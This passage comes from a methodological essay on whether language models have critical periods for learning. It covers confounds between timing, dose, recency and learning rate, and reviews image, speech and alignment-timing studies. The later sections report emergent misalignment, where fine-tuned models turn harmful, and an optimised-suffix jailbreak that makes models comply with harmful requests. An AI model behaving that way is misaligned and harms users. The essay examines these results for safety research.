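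One commentator, Karen Emmorey, asked whether motivation or cognitive ability might explain why some late first-language learners do better than others. Mayberry and Kluender answer that deaf people who discover sign language late are usually extremely motivated to learn it, although they have not measured this. They also point out that hundreds of studies have found normal nonverbal intelligence in deaf people. Memory is harder to rule out because working memory develops together with language. A child who grows up without language may also develop a weaker memory, which would make any later language harder to learn. That would be a lasting effect of the delay, but it would not require a special window for language.

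Several commentators suggested that the amount and quality of input may contribute to the effect of a late start in sign language, and Mayberry and Kluender agree. Most late learners get their sign language input through school, and those who attend with other deaf signers get far more of it. Both sign-language studies measured years of use, which does not capture this difference, just as years of residence does not capture differences in input among immigrants.

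Even so, the most extreme cases are hard to explain by too little practice. Bencie Woll described a deaf man who began to learn his first language, BSL, in his late twenties, and Mayberry and Kluender had studied another who began ASL at 21. After 25 and 30 years of signing, both still had only a limited command of grammar. These cases are much better evidence that delay does lasting harm than anything from second-language learners, who already have a grammar to build on.

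Groups of about ten people spread over several starting ages can show that a first language learned at 10 turns out worse than one learned at 5, but they cannot show whether learning ability drops suddenly at some age in between. Mayberry and Kluender themselves describe the agreed pattern in childhood as a steady decline.

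## Separating timing from dose, recency and learning rate in a training run

Researchers can control a training run much more closely than anyone can control an immigrant's exposure to English. They decide which tokens a model sees and in what order, and they can start every model from the same weights. But they still can't move an intervention without changing something else, because in any run

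start + length of the intervention + tail = length of the run

The tail is the training that follows the end of the intervention. The identity has the same form as the one linking starting age, exposure and age at testing. In a run of 100 billion tokens, it works out like this (in billions of tokens):

| Design | Start | Length | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention runs to the end | 0 | 100 | 0 |
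| | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Fixed length | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| | 45 | 10 | 45 |
| | 90 | 10 | 0 |

Starting an intervention later reduces the dose if the intervention runs to the end of training, as in Sam and colleagues' study. If the dose is fixed, a later start leaves less training afterwards, so the model has had less time to forget.

Suppose a fixed block of 10 billion tokens improves a safety score by 1 point when it starts at the beginning of training, by 5.5 points when it starts after 45 billion tokens, and by 10 points when it starts after 90 billion. The model may become more receptive during training, so that each billion tokens of delay adds 0.1 points. Or it may be equally receptive throughout but lose 0.1 points for every billion tokens of training after the block. Both explanations fit all three results exactly, and testing more starting points in runs of the same length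 would not distinguish between them.

Runs of different lengths would:

| Start | Tail | Length of run | Gain if only the start matters | Gain if only the tail matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 60 | 30 | 100 | 7 | 7 |
| 20 | 30 | 60 | 3 | 7 |
| 60 | 70 | 140 | 7 | 3 |

The longer runs also produce better-trained models, which may affect the score. Researchers can control for this by training a baseline model without the intervention for each length and measuring the gain over that baseline, which isn't possible in studies of immigrants.

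### The same tokens at a different learning rate

The identity leaves out the learning rate, which usually changes during a run. Each training step changes the weights by roughly this rule:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The gradient indicates how to change the weights to fit the current text, and η is the learning rate. Modern optimisers rescale the gradient, but η still largely determines the size of the step. If η falls linearly to zero over the run, it averages 95 percent of its peak in the first tenth and 5 percent in the last tenth. The same block of tokens can therefore move the weights about 19 times as far in the first tenth as in the last.

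In extreme cases, text shown late in training has almost no effect. Meta tried ending the training of its Llama 3 models with practice problems in mathematics. This helped the model with 8 billion weights a lot but didn't help the one with 405 billion. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, point out that the larger model's final stage lasted only about three updates, at a learning rate close to zero. The null result is therefore almost no evidence about whether the larger model could still have learned from such problems.

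Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, changed the order of the data and the learning-rate schedule separately. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens of web text, which they either shuffled or sorted by a quality score. One schedule kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. A cosine schedule lowered it along a smooth curve throughout the run, and a third schedule, called warmup-stable-decay, kept it constant for most of the run and lowered it near the end. These are the average scores on eight standard tests:

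| Learning rate | Shuffled | Best text last | Best text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 47.80 | 49.37 | 45.79 |
| Cosine | 49.13 | 49.73 | 47.63 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 50.56 | 50.34 | not reported |

Training on the best text last raised the average score by 1.57 points with a constant learning rate and by 0.60 with the cosine schedule, but lowered it by 0.22 with the third schedule. These averages are fairly noisy, and most of the 1.57-point gain comes from one science test, where the score rose from 30 to 39 percent. But Luo and colleagues also measured the loss on held-out high-quality text while varying how long the learning rate decayed and how low it went. The benefit of sorting the text by quality shrank steadily as the decay became longer or deeper, which is better evidence than any single pair of averages.

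Removing the decay alone does not solve the problem, because the shuffled data did worst at a constant rate. Decay reduces noise in the final weights. Averaging the last six checkpoints has a similar effect without shrinking the late updates, and with sorted data and a constant rate it scored 50.95, slightly above the best result in the table.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found the same reversal when it tested adding more curated text in the last tenth of training. This gave the best score of four configurations under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, but slightly lowered the score under a cosine schedule. This is probably because the cosine schedule had already cut the learning rate to about 12 percent of its peak when the last tenth began, while the warmup-stable-decay schedule was only starting to lower it. Someone who tested only the cosine schedule could have concluded that the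 model was past the stage when curated text helps.

In fine-tuning, too, the learning-rate schedule can hide an effect of order. In *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, Chen (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems answered under two conflicting conventions, changing only the order of the examples and the schedule. Across eight mixed or alternating orders, the share of answers in one convention varied by 4 percentage points under a cosine schedule and by 22 at a constant rate. When all the examples of one convention came before all those of the other, the share was 87 percent under the cosine schedule and differed by only about 2 points at a constant rate. So decay can hide the effect of fine-grained ordering but still leave the effect of a single large block visible.

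The learning rate schedule may also affect what a model learns afterwards. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) found that models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights did better after fine-tuning if pretraining had ended without a decay. So if an intervention works better before the decay than after it, the reason could be the decay rather than the amount of training the model has had.

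### How recency can look like a window

Researchers can work out roughly what a timing curve would look like if the model were equally receptive throughout. Most developers train with an optimiser called AdamW, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Bergsma and colleagues use this to calculate how much the update at step i contributes to the final weights:

cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

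Here λ is the strength of the shrinkage and T is the last step. The first term is the size of the update, and the other terms give the share of it that remains at step T.

The table below applies the formula to a run in which the product of the peak learning rate, λ and the number of steps is 3.3, close to the value in some of their experiments. In the table, 1 is the contribution of a full-sized update at the last step.

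| Position in the run | Constant rate | Straight decay to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At a constant learning rate, the most recent text contributes most. If the learning rate decays to zero, the contribution of text rises until about the middle of the run and then falls. The optimiser and the schedule alone produce this peak, even though it looks like a window in the middle of training.

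The formula doesn't capture all forgetting, because an early update can also become outdated as the rest of the model changes. Bergsma and colleagues therefore multiply the square root of cᵢ by a power of the share of training completed, which moves the peak later. To check the result, they reran finished models on their training text in the original order and measured how well the models predicted each part. The predicted and measured curves correlated at about 0.98, even for models much larger than those used to fit the formula.

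They also tested whether the curve predicts the best time to add special text. They trained models with 610 million weights on 50 billion tokens, including a block of 5 billion from a mix rich in computer code, and placed that block in a different tenth of the run each time. When the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak at 70 percent of training, the best slot came before the drop. When the learning rate decayed gradually to zero, the best slot was close to the end, though not at the very end.

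*Straight to Zero* (2025) reports a similar pattern in training runs with no special text. Models whose learning rate decayed to zero had the lowest loss on text from slightly before the end of training, while models trained at a constant learning rate fitted the last text best.

If the best point in training to introduce the data moves when researchers change only the schedule, it can't depend solely on how far the model has developed. Researchers should therefore compare a claimed window with the curve that recency and the learning rate would produce on their own. However, that curve predicts how well a model retains ordinary text, and an effect on behaviour could fade faster or more slowly.

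### Packing a dose or spreading it thinly

A dose of 10 billion tokens can fill every batch for a tenth of a 100-billion-token run, or make up a tenth of every batch throughout the run. These schedules differ in concentration, and changing the concentration usually changes the timing too.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes more than 250 runs that compare such arrangements. In the main experiments, the researchers took a model with 630 million weights, already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, and trained it on 21 billion more tokens, including 2.1 billion of mathematics. They put the mathematics in a final stage, either alone or mixed with web text. The more web text they mixed in, the earlier the stage had to begin. The table gives the arrangement with the best (lowest) loss on new mathematical text for each schedule.

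| Learning rate over the 21 billion tokens | Best arrangement tested | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | pure mathematics in the last tenth | 1.542 |
| Decays throughout | 20% mathematics over the last half | 1.611 |
| Decays from the start of the mathematics | pure mathematics in the last tenth | 1.539 |
| Decays only in the last 40% of the mathematics stage | pure mathematics in the last tenth | 1.516 |

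The ranking reverses between the first two rows, although the model, the text and the dose are the same. When the learning rate decayed throughout, the loss varied by about 0.068 between arrangements, roughly the gap between those two rows. The reversal also occurred with a larger model of a different design. Adding more mathematics left less room to vary its placement, and when it made up almost half of all tokens, the loss varied by only 0.007 with the learning rate decaying throughout.

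Weighting the dose by the learning rate explains part of this. The weighted dose is

E = ∫ η(t) γ(t) dt

where γ(t) is the share of intervention text in the batch at time t. When the rate decays throughout, mathematics packed into the last tenth gets about 7 percent of the peak rate on average. Spread over the last half, it gets about 27 percent, which makes the weighted dose almost four times as large.

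Equal weighted doses do not guarantee equal results. Spreading the mathematics over the whole run would raise its average learning rate to 51 percent of the peak, but the loss was 1.620, slightly worse than when the mathematics was confined to the last half. With the mathematics spread out, the model had seen the average mathematics token earlier and had trained on more web text since. At a constant learning rate, every arrangement has the same weighted dose, but packing the mathematics at the end still worked best, so recency or concentration must matter too.

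These experiments can't separate recency from concentration, since every diluted stage also started earlier. A cleaner test would keep the midpoint of the stage fixed. In a 100-billion-token run, researchers could train on 10 billion target tokens either undiluted, between the 45 and 55 billion marks, or mixed equally with other data, between 40 and 60 billion. If the learning rate is constant or falls in a straight line, both schedules give the same dose weighted by learning rate, and the target tokens are equally recent on average. A difference in the results would be good evidence that concentration matters.

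### Pausing the language schedule

Another way to remove the learning-rate confound is to give the intervention its own learning-rate schedule. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues did this in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), using abstract data that contains no language. Each example is a list of instructions to add a symbol to the top of a pile or remove the top one, and the model has to predict what is left. Earlier research suggested that a short warm-up on such data helps models learn language later.

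The researchers trained a model with 135 million weights on 2.69 billion tokens of educational web text. They inserted the same stage of abstract training after 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the language tokens. The language schedule paused during this stage, which used a separate optimiser, and then resumed where it had left off. The stage therefore had the same dose and learning rate at every insertion point.

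Finally, they fine-tuned each model on questions that require combining several facts. The scores, from three pretraining seeds per setting, measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Abstract training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.10 | 41.34 | 50.37 |
| Before language | 41.99 | 43.54 | 51.24 |
| After language, same learning rate | 23.57 | 25.07 | 44.96 |
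| After language, a tenth of that rate | 37.93 | 40.57 | 50.01 |

The early stage raised the three scores by 2.3 points on average. Stages in the middle of language training helped less, and a stage at the end didn't help at any of the three learning rates tested. Simple forgetting can't explain this pattern, because the early stage was followed by the most training, so its effect had the most time to wear off.

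The length of the tail is still confounded with timing, though, and a longer tail could be an advantage here. Abstract training at the original rate did severe damage when it came last, probably because it overwrote what the model knew about language. As the rate fell, the scores rose back towards the untouched model's, as we would expect if the stage did only harm. A stage at 50 percent may do similar damage, but the 1.3 billion tokens of language that follow can repair some of it. The early stage had no knowledge of language to overwrite. The learning rate during the tail also differs, since a model that gets the stage at 75 percent resumes language training at a much lower rate than one that gets it at the start.

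Shinnick and colleagues ran part of the experiment needed to separate these effects. They took checkpoints at several points after the early stage, fine-tuned each one, and compared it with a model that had seen the same amount of language but no abstract data. The early stage helped at every checkpoint. This design varies the amount of training after the stage while keeping the stage's start fixed. Repeating it with stages that start 25 or 50 percent of the way through training would show whether later stages do worse even when the same amount of training follows them.

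The study is good evidence that order matters when learning rate and dose are held constant, but weaker evidence for a window that closes early. The largest gain came from the only starting point at which the model's weights were still random, and the benefit could have declined gradually or abruptly before the next starting point tested, at 25 percent. The models were also small, and the material had little in common with alignment text.

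### Reversing the order

A simpler design swaps the text shown at the beginning and end of training. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 1 billion weights on up to 300 billion tokens. They sorted the same text in different ways, including by verb variety, and compared the results with random order. For a small model, they also reversed the verb-variety order so that the most varied text came first.

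Reversing the order removed much of the gain in accuracy, so much of that gain depended on the direction of sorting. But both sorted orders did better than random order on a measure of how far the model's output layer had degenerated late in training, so part of the effect seems to come from sorting in either direction.

Sorting also changed when the models saw each kind of text, because code, scientific abstracts and general web pages differ in vocabulary. Elgaar and Amiri therefore do not attribute the results to linguistic difficulty alone. The differences between orders were much smaller in the larger models.

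Even if two kinds of text, A and B, differ in only one respect, swapping their order changes the timing of both. If the model does better with A first, that could be because A works well early or because B works well late. A shuffled run provides a reference point, as in Luo and colleagues' table, but it also changes how concentrated each kind of text is.

### What each design can identify

| Design | Held fixed | Changes with the start | Can identify |
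|---|---|---|---|
| Start-time sweep, running to the end | run length, zero tail | dose, learning rate | the best start under one training recipe |
| Fixed-dose sliding block | dose, run length | tail, learning rate | the best slot under one recipe |
| Early-late swap | all the text, run length | position of the other text, learning rate | whether order matters |
| Block crossed with run length | dose | total training | separate effects of start and tail |

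The learning rate does not belong in the third column if it is constant or if the intervention has its own schedule, as in the abstract-data study. With a separate schedule, the learning rate can still differ during the tail.

A start-time sweep may be enough for a developer with a fixed recipe and budget. It shows when to begin, even if an earlier start works better only because it allows a larger dose. To show that the model is more receptive at a certain stage, a study must hold the dose fixed and vary the tail independently. Only the last design does this directly, and it still depends on models trained without the intervention to account for total training.

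If the learning rate is constant, researchers can cross start with run length using fewer tokens by branching from a shared control run. Trained separately, the four runs in the earlier example would take 400 billion tokens and their three controls another 300 billion. A single control run of 140 billion tokens can instead supply all three controls, as checkpoints at 60, 100 and 140 billion. Researchers can branch from it at 20 and 60 billion tokens, add the intervention, and train each branch for 80 billion tokens, testing it halfway and at the end. This covers all four combinations and their controls, and uses 300 billion tokens instead of 700 billion.

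The disadvantage is that developers normally finish training by decaying the learning rate, which can change the ranking. Adding a cooldown of the same length to every tested checkpoint would make the models more realistic and keep the ends of their training runs comparable. This would take more computation, but much less than training every model from scratch.

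## Experiments that impose a change at a chosen time

Even with a shared control run, experiments of this kind take far more compute than testing the checkpoints of an existing run. They are still needed because an abrupt shift in behaviour during a single run shows only when the behaviour changed, which isn't enough to conclude that developers should intervene around then. To learn whether an intervention works better at that point than at others, researchers have to intervene at several points.

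Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful answers rises by one point every ten steps of fine-tuning, and the model starts giving such answers when the tendency passes 10 points, at step 100. Corrective examples lower the tendency by 5 points whenever the model sees them. Without correction, a plot of harmful answers jumps at step 100, but a correction at step 50, 100 or 150 leaves the tendency at the same 15 points at step 200.

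### An "intervention window" without an intervention

In *Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop presentation at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) infer a window from how a model's behavior changed during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on medical or mathematical data with varying degrees of misalignment. They saved a checkpoint every two steps, and another model scored each one from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and for "evil" (actively seeking to harm or manipulate people). With misaligned medical data, hallucination rose sharply from step 2 and peaked at about 95, while evil rose later and peaked at about 40. Park and colleagues estimate the lead at 18 to 22 checkpoints and call it an "intervention window", in which developers could stop training, filter the data or fine-tune the model back.

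*Emergent Misalignment* includes no intervention at any checkpoint. Its limitations slide lists early stopping and corrective fine-tuning as untested, and its abstract says only that monitoring "could enable targeted interventions". Even the length of the gap is unclear. The slides date the onset of evil to steps 14 to 16, six or seven checkpoints after step 2.

Hallucination may also be a poor warning sign. With misaligned mathematical data, the hallucination score rose above 60 while the evil score stayed near zero. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that hallucination increases with any amount of fine-tuning, benign or malicious. In the version of that paper presented at ICLR, Wang et al. (2026) restored the alignment of misaligned models by fine-tuning them on a few hundred benign samples. So the window for that correction was still open after misalignment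 rose. Researchers could test whether the correction works better earlier by applying the same samples at several checkpoints before and after the rise.

Observing training can still suggest where to intervene. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied models trained to fill in hidden words. During a brief stretch of pretraining, parts of the model abruptly specialised in grammatical relations while the loss fell steeply. The researchers then suppressed this structure during training and found that it was necessary for developing grammatical abilities. But suppressing it only briefly improved the models, which nobody could have inferred from the original training run.

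### Blurred images

The founding experiment on critical periods in artificial networks imitated a childhood cataract. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a network to sort 32-by-32-pixel photographs into ten classes. For a set number of epochs (passes through the training images), they shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They then trained the network on sharp images for 160 epochs, the same number they gave a control network that never saw blurred images.

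If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with the control, and its final error was up to three times as high. Blurs that ended later also lasted longer, so the researchers ran another test in which they moved a 40-epoch blur through training. It did the most lasting harm around epoch 30, when the network was learning fastest, and little or none late in training. A late blur left no more time for recovery than an early one, so recovery time can't explain why it did less harm.

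The learning rate fell by 3 percent every epoch, reaching 40 percent of its starting value by epoch 30. This could explain part of the pattern, since a late blur changes the weights less. But if it explained the whole pattern, the first epochs would have been the most sensitive.

The falling learning rate is a bigger problem for the first experiment. After 60 epochs of blur, the rate was 16 percent of its starting value, so the network's training on sharp images, weighted by learning rate, was about a sixth of the control's. Achille and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment at a constant rate. The loss in performance still appeared, but took longer to develop. It also appeared with another optimiser, other network designs, and handwritten digits instead of photographs.

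They then tried other kinds of damage:

| Early training material | Lasting effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blurred images | severe |
| Random noise instead of images | clearly milder |
| Images upside down | almost none |
| Labels swapped between classes | almost none |

The last two rows are hard to explain with any theory in which early training simply counts for more. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network recovers easily if only its high-level features are wrong, because it can keep the low-level ones. Blur wrongly teaches the network that photographs have no fine detail, whereas noise contains no information about photographs.

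These experiments show that timing matters for one kind of damage, but they do not show an abrupt change, and the researchers describe the transition as smooth.

### The Fisher-information account

To explain the effect, Achille and colleagues used Fisher information, which measures how much a network's predictions change when its weights change slightly. They summed it over all the weights:

tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p(y | x)‖²

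Here p(y | x) is the probability the network gives to label y for image x, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The average is over the training images and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. A large value means small changes to the weights would alter the predictions a lot.

Fisher information rose steeply early in training and then fell, even though accuracy kept improving slowly. The network's sensitivity to 40 epochs of blurred images rose and fell at about the same time. A network trained on sharp images relied mostly on its middle layers, while one trained on blurred images relied on its top layers. If the blur ended early, the network partly shifted back to its middle layers, but if it ended late, this reliance hardly changed. The researchers conclude that a network first builds strong connections and then loses the ability to redistribute them.

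This part of the study is observational. The researchers used a fit with three free parameters to match two curves that both peak early, and they did not change Fisher information independently to see whether sensitivity changed too. They checked one alternative, the size and variability of the gradients, and found no such pattern.

### Making the window shrink

Evidence for a cause is stronger if changing the supposed cause changes the window. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment, resetting the learning rate to its initial value when the blur ended. The reset almost closed the accuracy gap, and it closed the gap completely in a similar experiment where the early stage used only 1,000 sharp images. The higher the learning rate after the damage, the better the network recovered.

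Achille and colleagues' constant-rate control used a learning rate of 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment. It shows that the loss doesn't require a falling rate, but the updates may have been too small to undo what the network had learned from blurred images. Achille and colleagues wrote that no amount of further training could overcome the damage, but Pawlak's result suggests that this was true only at low learning rates. Knudsen calls a period critical only if its effects are irreversible, so this one is sensitive rather than critical.

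When Achille and colleagues increased weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, the sensitive period became longer and less sharp. Here too, the timing depends partly on the training settings.

### How little a network needs

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for the simplest network that shows the effect. In a linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, so mathematicians can follow the training exactly. Theirs had two pathways, like two eyes, with D layers each, and added their outputs:

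y = (W_a,D … W_a,1 + W_b,D … W_b,1) x

The task splits into separate features, each with a strength s, which is a singular value of the matrix that links inputs to correct outputs. Let a and b be the parts of s that the two pathways have learned. If all the layers of a pathway start equally strong, training follows this equation, apart from a constant that sets the speed:

da/dt = D × a^(2 − 2/D) × (s − a − b)

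The equation for b is the same with a and b swapped. The last factor is the part of the feature that neither pathway has learned yet. When it reaches zero, learning stops, and blocking a pathway after that has no effect. Because of the middle factor, the stronger pathway learns faster in a network with more than one layer, so any early lead grows.

For example, let s be 1 and let both pathways start at 0.01. Block pathway b until a reaches 0.1, then let both learn until nothing remains:

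| Layers per pathway | Final share of a | Final share of b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 2 | 91% | 9% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% |

The same head start has little effect with one layer and almost decides the outcome with three. Kleinman and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training four-layer networks at a constant learning rate. When they blocked one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every feature. The same block at epoch 400 affected only the weaker features, which the network had not yet learned, and at epoch 750 it changed nothing. Each feature therefore has its own window, which closes once the network has learned it. Averaging over many features could hide these windows, as averaging over seeds can.

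The block did not make these networks less accurate, because the open pathway compensated for the blocked one. To study lasting harm, the researchers used a second task: filling in a 100 by 100 table from 2,000 known entries. They first trained networks on a table built from ten underlying patterns, then for 30,000 epochs on one built from five. The longer the first stage, the worse a three-layer network filled in the second table. The harm disappeared when 3,000 or more entries were known.

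Many different tables fit a small number of entries, so the network can keep leftover patterns from the first task without contradicting the data. With more entries, only the right table fits. Kleinman and colleagues also found no harm in a one-layer network, but this is weak evidence that depth is necessary, because such a network can't infer missing entries with or without the first task. The experiments give stronger evidence that depth and the structure of the data are enough to produce the effect, without a falling learning rate or any programmed loss of learning ability.

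### Finding where a window ends

Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, tried to find when such a period ends. In each of 200 runs, they trained a network for 200 epochs, starting with three randomly altered copies of each image and dropping to one after a different epoch. This sweep is far denser than any in the alignment studies. They placed the end of the period at epoch 24. Only cut-offs around epoch 60 produced better models, but the researchers judged the gain too small to justify the extra computation.

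Epoch 24 is thus a compromise between accuracy and compute, and the researchers did not test for a break in the trend. With later cut-offs, the network also trained on more extra copies, so ordinary diminishing returns could produce the same curve.

To avoid 200 runs, they looked for a signal within a single one. They measured how far the weights had turned away from their starting direction, plotted this against time with both axes scaled to their maximum, and took the period to end when the slope fell below 45 degrees. This also gave epoch 24. But if the axes end at the highest values the run reaches, the average slope of the whole curve is exactly 45 degrees, so any curve that rises fast and then slows down must cross that threshold somewhere. For example, a square-root curve, which has no break, crosses it a quarter of the way through.

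The rule is still useful because it cut training time by 49 to 66 percent across five image datasets, while accuracy changed by between −2.4 and +1.0 percentage points.

### Language models that learn a second language late

*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tests language models for two effects that linguists describe in people. Late starters learn a second language less well, and people who stop using their first language after childhood rarely forget it. The researchers trained two kinds of model from scratch: GPT-2, which has 137 million weights and predicts the next token, and RoBERTa, which has 125 million and fills in hidden tokens.

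The researchers trained the models on 600 million tokens of subtitles, books and Wikipedia articles in each language, with six passes over the data. English was the second language, after German or Finnish, and they then reversed the order to see what happened to English when it came first.

| Training schedule | English as second language | English as first language |
|---|---|---|
| English only | best | kept improving |
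| Both languages alternating from the start | slightly worse than a late start | as good as when second |
| First language, then second | as good as alternating, or better | almost completely forgotten |
| First language, then both | worse than a complete switch in GPT-2, better in RoBERTa | kept |
| First language, then second with a penalty on change | much worse | partly kept |

One of the tests, BLiMP, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 50 percent, and people agree with the test's answers 89 percent of the time. GPT-2 scored about 75 percent whether it learned English late or alongside the other language. So ordinary training produced neither of the human effects. In another experiment, the models trained on each language's text 48 times instead of six. They still learned English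 well after a late start and lost much of their first language.

The penalty in the last row is a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that discourages certain changes to the weights:

loss = loss on second language + λ × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value at the end of first-language training, and Fᵢ is its Fisher information, which Achille and colleagues had tracked. The penalty discourages changes to weights that matter for the first language. With the penalty, both human effects appeared together. The strength λ controls the trade-off between the two languages, and keeping the first language at the level of a monolingual model raised the loss on the second by roughly 1.5. For the main comparisons, the researchers used the strength at which performance on the two languages was about equal (20 for GPT-2 and 150 for RoBERTa).

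This result contradicts the claim that any successful statistical learner will develop a critical period. It also shows that a loss of learning ability is enough to create one, though Constantinescu and colleagues add that people need not work this way. They imposed the penalty only at the switch between languages. If they had also imposed it earlier or later and the decline in English had moved with it, they would have shown that the timing of the penalty determines when the decline happens.

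The absence of a window in ordinary training is less certain. The researchers restarted the learning rate when training on the second language began, as is usual in fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that this may have made the models artificially adaptable. Pawlak's experiment shows how much a restart can hide. Models that started English late were also trained only on English at the end, so recency and concentration may have offset a disadvantage from starting late.

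### Speech models and hidden traces

In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained speech models on recordings of parents talking to small children in Japanese or French, then switched each model to English at one of ten points, from 5,000 to 120,000 steps. Every model then had 120,000 steps of English. The models that switched later distinguished English sounds at least as well as those that switched earlier. But they had also had more training in total, and Koga and colleagues suspect that training in any language helps with this task.

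A model can learn a second language well and still carry lasting effects of the first. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, as happens to children adopted abroad. A model switched from German to French soon recognised German no better than if it ignored the sound, and it reached 93.6 percent accuracy in French, against 93.7 for a model trained only on French. Yet models relearned their lost language 14 percent faster than models that had never been trained on it learned it. Replacing the earliest layers with those of a model without that history removed at least a significant part of the advantage.

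The replacement is good causal evidence about where the trace lies, but it does not show a window, because the researchers varied how long the model trained on the first language rather than when it received a fixed amount of it.

### Do these results carry over to alignment?

These results may not apply to chatbots, partly because the networks tested are much smaller and only sort tiny photographs. Most of these experiments also damage the early input and measure what the network fails to recover, whereas alignment studies add useful text and measure how much of its effect lasts. Evidence that early blur does permanent harm therefore wouldn't establish that the benefits of early alignment text last.

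The effect also depends on the kind of change. In the image networks, blur had a lasting effect but upside-down images did not, and in the speech models the traces were in the lowest layers. If alignment text mainly affects high-level behaviour, these results suggest, if anything, that a model can learn that behaviour late in training. This is only an analogy, because nobody knows whether a model learns values more the way it learns fine detail or the way it learns labels.

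*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes inserting new facts at early, middle and late stages of pretraining in OLMo models. At a constant learning rate, the models did not learn significantly more per exposure at later stages. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) reports that OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights learned less new knowledge and forgot more when training started from late checkpoints. Checkpoints from the middle of pretraining gave the best overall results, because early ones were still poor at language. The best point to introduce alignment text could likewise differ from the point where a model learns most readily.

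Results may also differ between model families. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) compares models trained further on more recent text. On questions about events after their original training data ended, OLMo2-7B and Gemma-3-1B improved by 0.09 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Llama-3.2-1B got slightly worse. The paper links this to how much training each model had already received relative to its size, but warns that the families also differ in data and design. Comparing finished models can't separate these causes, so researchers would have to give the same new text to checkpoints from a single run.

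## What studies of alignment timing have found

The three alignment-timing studies from 2026 favour different times, and within each study the best time also depends on the test.

### Safety text from 0, 20 or 60 percent of pretraining

In January 2026, Sam and colleagues reported training models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. They introduced safety material after 0, 20 or 60 percent of the tokens and continued it until the end of pretraining, while one model never received it. Before the safety material was introduced, the models saw only text that an automatic rater had judged safe. The model that never received the material is therefore not an ordinary baseline, because harmful pages had been filtered out of its training data.

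In one version of the experiment, the researchers inserted a warning tag at random positions in harmful text, so that the model learned to predict the tag wherever text was dangerous. A generation method called SafeBeam uses the tag to filter answers. It keeps ten candidate answers going and drops the half in which the tag is most likely to come next. Under ordinary sampling, the model picks each token from the ten most probable tokens.

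| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20 or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on school mathematics | 20%, with 0% also good | 0% |
| Attack with an optimised suffix | no clear difference | 20 or 60% |

The attack in the last row searches for a string of characters that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure" when added to a harmful request. Against this attack, the earliest start loses its advantage under SafeBeam, so which start is best depends on more than the decoding method.

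Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general language first, and that safety text at the very beginning may interfere with this and teach only shallow rules. They did not test this explanation, and their capability scores count against part of it, because they showed no sign of interference with basic learning. The model with safety text from the start had the highest average on seven standard tests (37.2 percent, against 35.6 for the 60 percent start) and answered more than twice as many trivia questions correctly.

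### Could the dose explain the middle starts?

The three starts also differ in the number of intervention tokens the model gets. A model that starts at 20 percent gets 80 percent of the full amount, and one that starts at 60 percent gets 40 percent. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that timing must matter beyond quantity, because their main effects are "not monotonic in the number of intervention tokens".

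That reply rules out only the simplest dose effect, in which more is always better. Suppose timing has no effect at all, and the safety material lowers the attack success rate by 50 × d × (1.2 − d) percentage points, where d is the share of the full dose:

| Start | Dose d | Fall in attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 10 points |
| 20% | 0.8 | 16 points |
| 60% | 0.4 | 16 points |
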